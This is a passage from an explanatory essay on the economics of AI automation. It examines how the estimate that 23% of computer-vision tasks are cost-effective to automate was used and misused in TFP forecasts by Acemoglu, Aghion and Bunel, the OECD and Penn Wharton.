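Recent prices support the critics' case. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared 19 general models with 1,667 people at telling real portraits from artificial ones. Each model first saw four labelled examples. The listed prices include 1.25 and 2.5 for xAI's Grok 4.3, and 0.07 and 0.26 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Flash. Providers normally quote input and output prices in dollars per million tokens (small units of text or image). If an image takes about 1,000 tokens, a judgement with four examples costs less than a cent on either model. At one cent per check, the $14,400 a year that the bakery could save would pay for about 1.4 million checks.

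This shows that a general model can make some visual judgements very cheaply without a custom system. But the price excludes the camera, the software that acts on the answer and the cost of mistakes, so a low price does not mean the bakery should buy one. The models' stated confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right, which is a problem for partial automation because a firm would like to send only the doubtful cases to a person.

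Evidence on customisation is thinner. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes a market in which firms fine-tune models with their own data and pay developers for both the fine-tuning and later use. It says fine-tuning is widely regarded as essential for complex specialist work, which supports Svanberg and colleagues. But it also says cheaper computing is making fine-tuning available to smaller companies, which weakens the assumption that customisation costs millions. It cites a 37% gain in accuracy from fine-tuned models, a figure from the consultancy PwC that it found in another publication. Even if the figure is right, it does not show whether the gain was worth the price or how many tasks needed it.

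Evidence from actual use supports the claim that language models generalise across jobs. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) matched 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot to O\*NET work activities. People used it most, and most successfully, for gathering information, writing and explaining, and most occupations involve some work of this kind. But the chatbot was free, and the study did not compare what AI would cost a firm with the wages it might save. The study also relied on another AI model to judge whether Copilot had completed each task. In a separate check, that model's ratings agreed only weakly with those of human judges, whose ratings agreed little better with one another.

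Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, found that use of ChatGPT at work was broad but shallow. They matched about 790,000 work-related conversations to O\*NET tasks, and only 0.4% of occupations showed use in at least three-quarters of their tasks. The users had free access, so price cannot explain this, although many conversations were with older models. They also tested an AI agent, built on the model Kimi-k2.5, on nearly 5,000 simulated work assignments in nine occupations. The agent usually followed the right overall steps but made only about 60% of the required software calls correctly. Newer models may do better. With error rates like these, a firm would have to pay people to check the work, and any comparison of AI costs with wages should include that expense.

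Firm size offers a more direct test, because the 23% figure depends heavily on it. Svanberg and colleagues cited a survey in which the few US firms that used AI were disproportionately large and accounted for 18% of employment. Henseke analysed a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, 12% of whom used generative AI for their jobs. Workers in more exposed occupations were more likely to use it, and this link was stronger among graduates and people with a say in workplace decisions. The link was no stronger in larger workplaces, as one would expect of a tool with almost no set-up cost. This suggests that the size barrier in "Beyond AI Exposure" does not apply to ordinary use of generative AI. It may still apply to replacing workers, because Henseke found no clear effect of adoption on which tasks people did.

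Most of the remaining costs come from fitting AI into a workplace. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed experiments on generative AI and found productivity gains of 20–60% in controlled settings but 15–30% in field experiments. Gains were generally even lower in non-experimental studies of workplaces that had adopted AI, which the reviewers took as a sign that AI is difficult to implement and integrate. Each firm has to deal with those difficulties itself, even when thousands of firms rent the same model.

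## How economists used the 23% figure in forecasts

The 23% figure describes what US firms would have found worth automating at the costs of the early 2020s. A growth forecast also depends on what firms will find worth automating five or ten years later. Svanberg and colleagues simulated this, but Daron Acemoglu, who wrote the best-known forecast to use their work, used the 23% figure and not the simulations in his main estimate.

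### The paper's own simulations

The simulations start in 2022 and change only the cost of a vision system, which falls by 10%, 20% or 50% a year. Half of vision tasks become cost-effective by 2026 if costs halve every year, but fewer than half are cost-effective even in 2042 if costs fall by 10% a year. Halving the cost every year reduces it to one-sixteenth in four years. The same reduction takes about 12 years at 20% a year and 26 years at 10%.

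Svanberg and colleagues did not say which path was most likely. They cited an estimate that computing gets 22% cheaper each year, but warned that whichever cost fell most slowly, such as data or engineers' time, would determine how fast the overall cost fell. Some of the paper's authors, including Fleming, were a little more hopeful in a later summary, Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*. They pointed out that better performance at the same price is also a fall in cost, because a firm could settle for the old performance and pay less. On that view, the cost of AI is falling faster than chip prices are.

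On the fastest simulated path, half of vision work would be worth automating by 2026, while on the slowest the share would have barely moved from 23%. Surveys of AI use cannot show which path is closer to reality, because the simulations estimate where automation would be profitable, not where firms have adopted it. Testing them would require the full cost of a comparable system in 2026, and the evidence on costs is mixed. Engineers' wages have risen, but firms can now rent general models that make some visual judgements for less than a cent each. A firm that still hires a team to build its own system may be on the slowest path or an even slower one. For a firm that can rent a model, the price of the model itself has probably fallen faster than in any of the simulations.

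Svanberg and colleagues also used the simulations to estimate yearly job losses. They assumed that every firm automates a task in the year it becomes worthwhile, which surely overstates the speed. Even so, the yearly loss of vision work stays below 11%, the share of jobs that American private employers eliminate in a normal year, when falling costs drive automation, but may briefly exceed it when shared systems do.

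This comparison is less reassuring than it seems. The 11% counts whole jobs across the economy, while the simulated losses are parts of jobs, measured against pay for vision tasks. The comparison also leaves out the 23% that was already worth automating at the start, which is twice the normal rate. "Beyond AI Exposure" mentions this "initial wave" briefly, but the Brookings article bases its account of job loss on it. In that article, Fleming and his co-authors expected significant disruption first, mostly in very large organisations, and then a slowdown while the remaining tasks waited for cheaper or shared systems. They wanted retraining to start with workers in those organisations.

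National employment figures would be a poor test of this two-phase account, because even if firms completed the whole first wave in a single year, it would affect only 0.4% of US pay.

### Acemoglu's ten-year forecast

Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, wanted to know how much AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The method in Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) relies on Hulten's theorem. It implies that the gain in TFP is roughly the share of GDP that a technology affects, multiplied by the average cost saving in that share. The calculation has four steps:

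1. Tasks exposed to AI account for 20% of GDP. This comes from the ratings in *GPTs are GPTs*, weighted by pay.
2. Firms can profitably use AI in 23% of those tasks, so AI affects 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of GDP.
3. AI saves 27% of labour costs in the affected tasks. This is the average from two experiments, one on writing with ChatGPT (40%) and one on customer service (14%). Labour makes up 53.5% of costs in the exposed industries, so the overall saving is 14.4%.
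4. The gain in TFP over ten years is 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.66%, or a little over 0.06 percentage points a year.

Without the second step, the forecast gain would be 2.9%, so applying the 23% figure cuts it by more than three-quarters. Using the figure this way has three problems.

Acemoglu writes that the base estimates of Svanberg and colleagues imply that firms can profitably automate 23% of vision tasks "within 10 years". "Beyond AI Exposure" gives no such time frame, because its 23% is the share at current costs. A 2024 article on MIT's alumni site, *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, later repeated the ten-year version as the paper's own finding. The number could still be a fair guess if firms need a decade to act on what is already profitable, but Svanberg and colleagues did not estimate how slowly firms adopt technology.

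Another problem is that Acemoglu applies the 23% figure, which comes from vision tasks that account for 1.6% of pay, to AI tasks worth 20% of GDP. He describes computer vision as a subset of the technologies that Eloundou and colleagues rated, but Svanberg and colleagues say those ratings cover only language tasks. If they are right, Acemoglu applies the figure to tasks largely different from the ones it was based on.

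The most serious problem is that the 23% is a rate of replacement, while Acemoglu's exposed tasks include many in which AI would only assist workers. The 27% saving comes from people who kept their jobs and worked faster with an AI assistant, and their employers did not have to justify a custom vision system costing millions of dollars. The calculation therefore combines the high cost of replacing workers with the modest savings from assisting them, and both lower the result.

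Acemoglu acknowledged much of this in a footnote, where he wrote that the extrapolation is "not an innocuous step", that the profitable share could differ for other kinds of AI, and that no other source was available for them. He could have shown results for a range of values in the main estimate, but he did lack a better number. He also wrote that only a larger share of affected tasks would make a sizeable difference to the result.

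Acemoglu writes that if costs fell "very rapidly, such as 10% a year", the profitable share might reach 30% and the TFP gain about 0.9%. He considers that rate aggressive because cheaper chips do not make programmers or data cheaper, and because current AI systems have limits. But it is the slowest of the three rates that Svanberg and colleagues simulated.

Acemoglu even regards 0.66% as a probable upper limit. Few American firms had invested in AI by 2019, reorganising work around a new technology is slow and expensive, and the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks, such as diagnosing a persistent cough, lowers the estimate by about a quarter. These are reasonable grounds for caution about the next few years, but they do not show that 23% is correct.

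Some criticism concerned what the forecast leaves out. One critic thought the multiplication a good starting point but objected that it ignores AI that improves work that machines already do, which is how electricity and cheap steel produced much of their growth. The same critic doubted that exposure and savings measured with the models of 2022 and 2023 would hold for a decade. The forecast also excludes new kinds of work and faster scientific progress. Acemoglu accepts that the gains from new tasks could in principle exceed the savings on existing ones, and he assumes that AI will not significantly improve science within ten years. If he is wrong about science, the error could matter far more than the choice between 23% and some higher share, because faster research can keep adding to growth.

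Acemoglu told MIT that the article was written "in a very transparent way" and that people were free to dispute its exclusions or its numbers. Later in the same interview he said, with fewer caveats, that AI would affect office tasks that make up "essentially about 5 percent of the economy". That is very close to the 4.6% figure, which depends on a result about cameras and image recognition.

### Aghion and Bunel's reply

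In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion of the Collège de France and Simon Bunel of the Banque de France kept Acemoglu's formula but changed the numbers. They raised two objections to the 23%. First, holding it constant for ten years assumes that AI will not get cheaper in that time. Second, the profitable share might be different for generative AI than for computer vision, and would probably grow faster. As evidence of faster growth, they cited machines' more spectacular recent progress in understanding handwriting and speech, although reading handwriting is itself a form of computer vision.

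They quantified only the objection about falling costs. From the simulations in "Beyond AI Exposure", they found that the profitable share would reach about 50% within ten years if costs fell by 22% a year, and about 80% if costs halved every year. They therefore proposed a range of 23% to 80%, with 50% as their baseline.

Aghion and Bunel are right that the share should rise, but their route to 50% is weak. The 22% yearly fall they use is in the price of computing, while the simulations reduce the cost of the whole system. Computing is a small part of that cost, and Svanberg and colleagues had already included a 22% yearly fall in its price in their base estimate. Cheaper chips alone would hardly change the 23%, so Acemoglu's argument is stronger on this point. The case for 80% is weaker still, because it relies on the computing power of language models doubling every nine to ten months.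 That reflects how much computing developers use, not how much its price has fallen. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that doubling the capacity of chips need not halve costs.

There are better reasons to choose a number near 50%. The 2024 paper's "bare-bones" case gives 49% without assuming anything about future prices. The figure is much higher if firms share systems.

Changing this one number does not turn Acemoglu's forecast into an optimistic one. With the other inputs unchanged, a simple recalculation gives these results:

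| Profitable share of exposed tasks | Share of GDP affected | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 4.6% | 0.66% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 80% | 16% | 2.3% |

Aghion and Bunel's baseline forecast is 0.68 percentage points a year, or about 6.8% over the decade, which is about ten times Acemoglu's. Besides a higher profitable share, they assume that 60% of tasks are exposed, where Acemoglu assumes 20%, and that AI saves 40% of labour costs instead of 27%. They also use a slightly higher labour share. The difference in exposure raises their forecast by a factor of 3, more than the factor of 2.2 that comes from replacing the 23% figure.

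The 60% is also somewhat doubtful. It comes from a study that rates abilities instead of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel assume that a share of tasks can stand in for a share of GDP. A looser definition of exposure probably includes work where AI helps less, yet they apply the same 50% and 40% saving to all of it. As a check, they also estimated AI's effect from past technologies. If AI matched the digital boom in the United States, it would add 0.8 points a year to productivity growth, and if it matched electricity in Europe, it would add 1.3. These estimates don't use the 23%, but they assume that AI is comparable to electricity, which a sceptic would dispute.

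### The OECD and Penn Wharton forecasts

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, used the figure differently, as a possible rate of AI adoption. In *Miracle or Myth*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) considered two rates for adoption by firms within ten years, 23% and 40%. They justified the lower rate partly by how fast firms had adopted electricity, and partly by Svanberg and colleagues' result and Acemoglu's use of it. The higher rate matched the spread of computers and the internet, and they thought it compatible with faster falls in the cost of computer vision.

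The match with the electricity figure is a coincidence and lends the 23% little support, because the electricity figure is a share of firms after a decade and the 23% is a share of pay at current costs. Still, the OECD economists at least had a second reason for their choice, and they also showed results for a higher rate.

Filippucci and colleagues forecast that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth. Even the bottom of that range is nearly four times Acemoglu's estimate, although both used the 23% figure. Much of the gap comes from the assumed saving per task. Filippucci and colleagues assumed 30% and applied it to labour and capital together, reasoning that a programmer who finishes sooner also frees the computer and the office. Acemoglu counted only the labour saved, which reduced the saving to 14.4%. In the OECD model, cheaper output from one industry also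 lowers costs in others.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, used the figure more directly in 2025. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon cites Svanberg and colleagues for the assumption that firms will "eventually" automate 23% of exposed tasks. Acemoglu had used the figure in a ten-year forecast, but Arnon treats it as a long-run level. Arnon does not fully keep to this assumption, because the projection also lets the profitable share grow over the following decades.

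Arnon starts from 40% exposure, twice Acemoglu's figure, because they interpret the task scores of Eloundou and colleagues differently. Those scores gave 0.5 to tasks where AI could do 50–90% of the work. Acemoglu read the score as 50% and excluded those tasks, while Arnon went back to the original definition and included them at 70%. Arnon's reading seems better, and putting 40% into Acemoglu's calculation doubles the result to 1.3%, almost as much as Aghion and Bunel's 50% would add. Arnon projects that AI will raise TFP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075.

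Arnon also found that employment in jobs that generative AI could do entirely was 0.75% lower in 2024 than in 2021. Those jobs make up only about 1% of the total, and the comparison does not show that AI caused the fall. Nor does it test the first wave that Fleming and colleagues predicted for computer vision.

| Forecast | Share used | What the share stands for | TFP gain over about ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
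| Acemoglu | 23% | exposed tasks where AI is profitable within ten years | 0.66% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 50% (range 23–80%) | exposed tasks where AI is profitable within ten years | 6.8% (range 0.7–12.4%) |
| Filippucci and colleagues | 23% or 40% | adoption of AI after ten years | 2.5–6% |
| Arnon | 23%, rising later | exposed tasks that firms eventually automate | 1.5% by 2035 |

The OECD soon moved away from the 23% figure. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) started with surveys of firms that use AI in their core business, then projected adoption based on how electricity, computers and the internet, and mobile phones spread. They expect 30% to about 60% of US firms to use AI this way by 2034, so even their slow-adoption case is above 23%. Their policy brief does not cite Svanberg and colleagues. They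 forecast that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, a measure that is usually higher than TFP growth.

OECD work in 2026 also compares several speeds of adoption. Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026) describes the slow, medium and fast scenarios in the organisation's latest growth report, which puts labour productivity growth in the G7 countries at only 0.6% a year between 2014 and 2023. The OECD's *AI meets trade* (2026) also considers different adoption paths and adds the effects of international trade. Comparing several speeds is sounder for a ten-year forecast than borrowing the 23%. Surveys of adoption cover every way in which firms obtain AI, including subscriptions, and forecasters can update them each year. They are less useful for judging whether firms that use AI have found it worth the money,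 which was the question Svanberg and colleagues set out to answer.

### The paper's standing among AI forecasters

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI also read the paper. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that pays for much of the research on those risks, helps fund Thompson's FutureTech project, according to the disclosure in the Brookings article. That does not mean it paid for this paper.

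In an online discussion of FutureTech's funding, one admirer ranked "Beyond AI Exposure" among the ten best recent papers on the economics of AI. The admirer, who had once applied for an internship with the project, liked that the paper modelled the decisions of individual firms, which neither exposure studies nor models of the whole economy had done. Another participant asked how the work would help to prevent a catastrophe. The admirer answered that rapid automation could itself be dangerous, so people needed to understand its economics.

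But even the admirer doubted that expert AI forecasters would learn much from the paper, because they already knew that firms automate when it saves money, and a result confined to computer vision was too narrow to change their expectations. The admirer thought it would be more useful to economists, policymakers and journalists, and hoped somebody would extend the method to language models. Economists did use the paper, but Acemoglu and Arnon applied its computer vision result to language models without redoing the cost estimates.
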